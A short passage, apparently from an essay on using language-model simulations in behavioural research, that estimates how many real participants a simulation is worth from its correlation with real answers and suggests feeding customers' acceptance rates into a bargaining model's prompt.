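real people would give on their own, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real answers. At 0.6, 200 people would be worth about 312. At 0.14, the figure for Park and colleagues' public goods game, they would be worth about 204, so the researchers might as well ignore the simulation and ask four more people. Hullman and colleagues also caution that the gains may be modest when behaviour varies a lot.

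A company whose model bargains with customers could likewise record how often they accept each kind of offer from the model and put those rates in the prompt. The rates would also reflect that people treat a model differently from a person. The prompt should then tell the model to use the rates to work out the best offer before making one, since GPT-4 could predict its partner's moves and still fail to act on those predictions.
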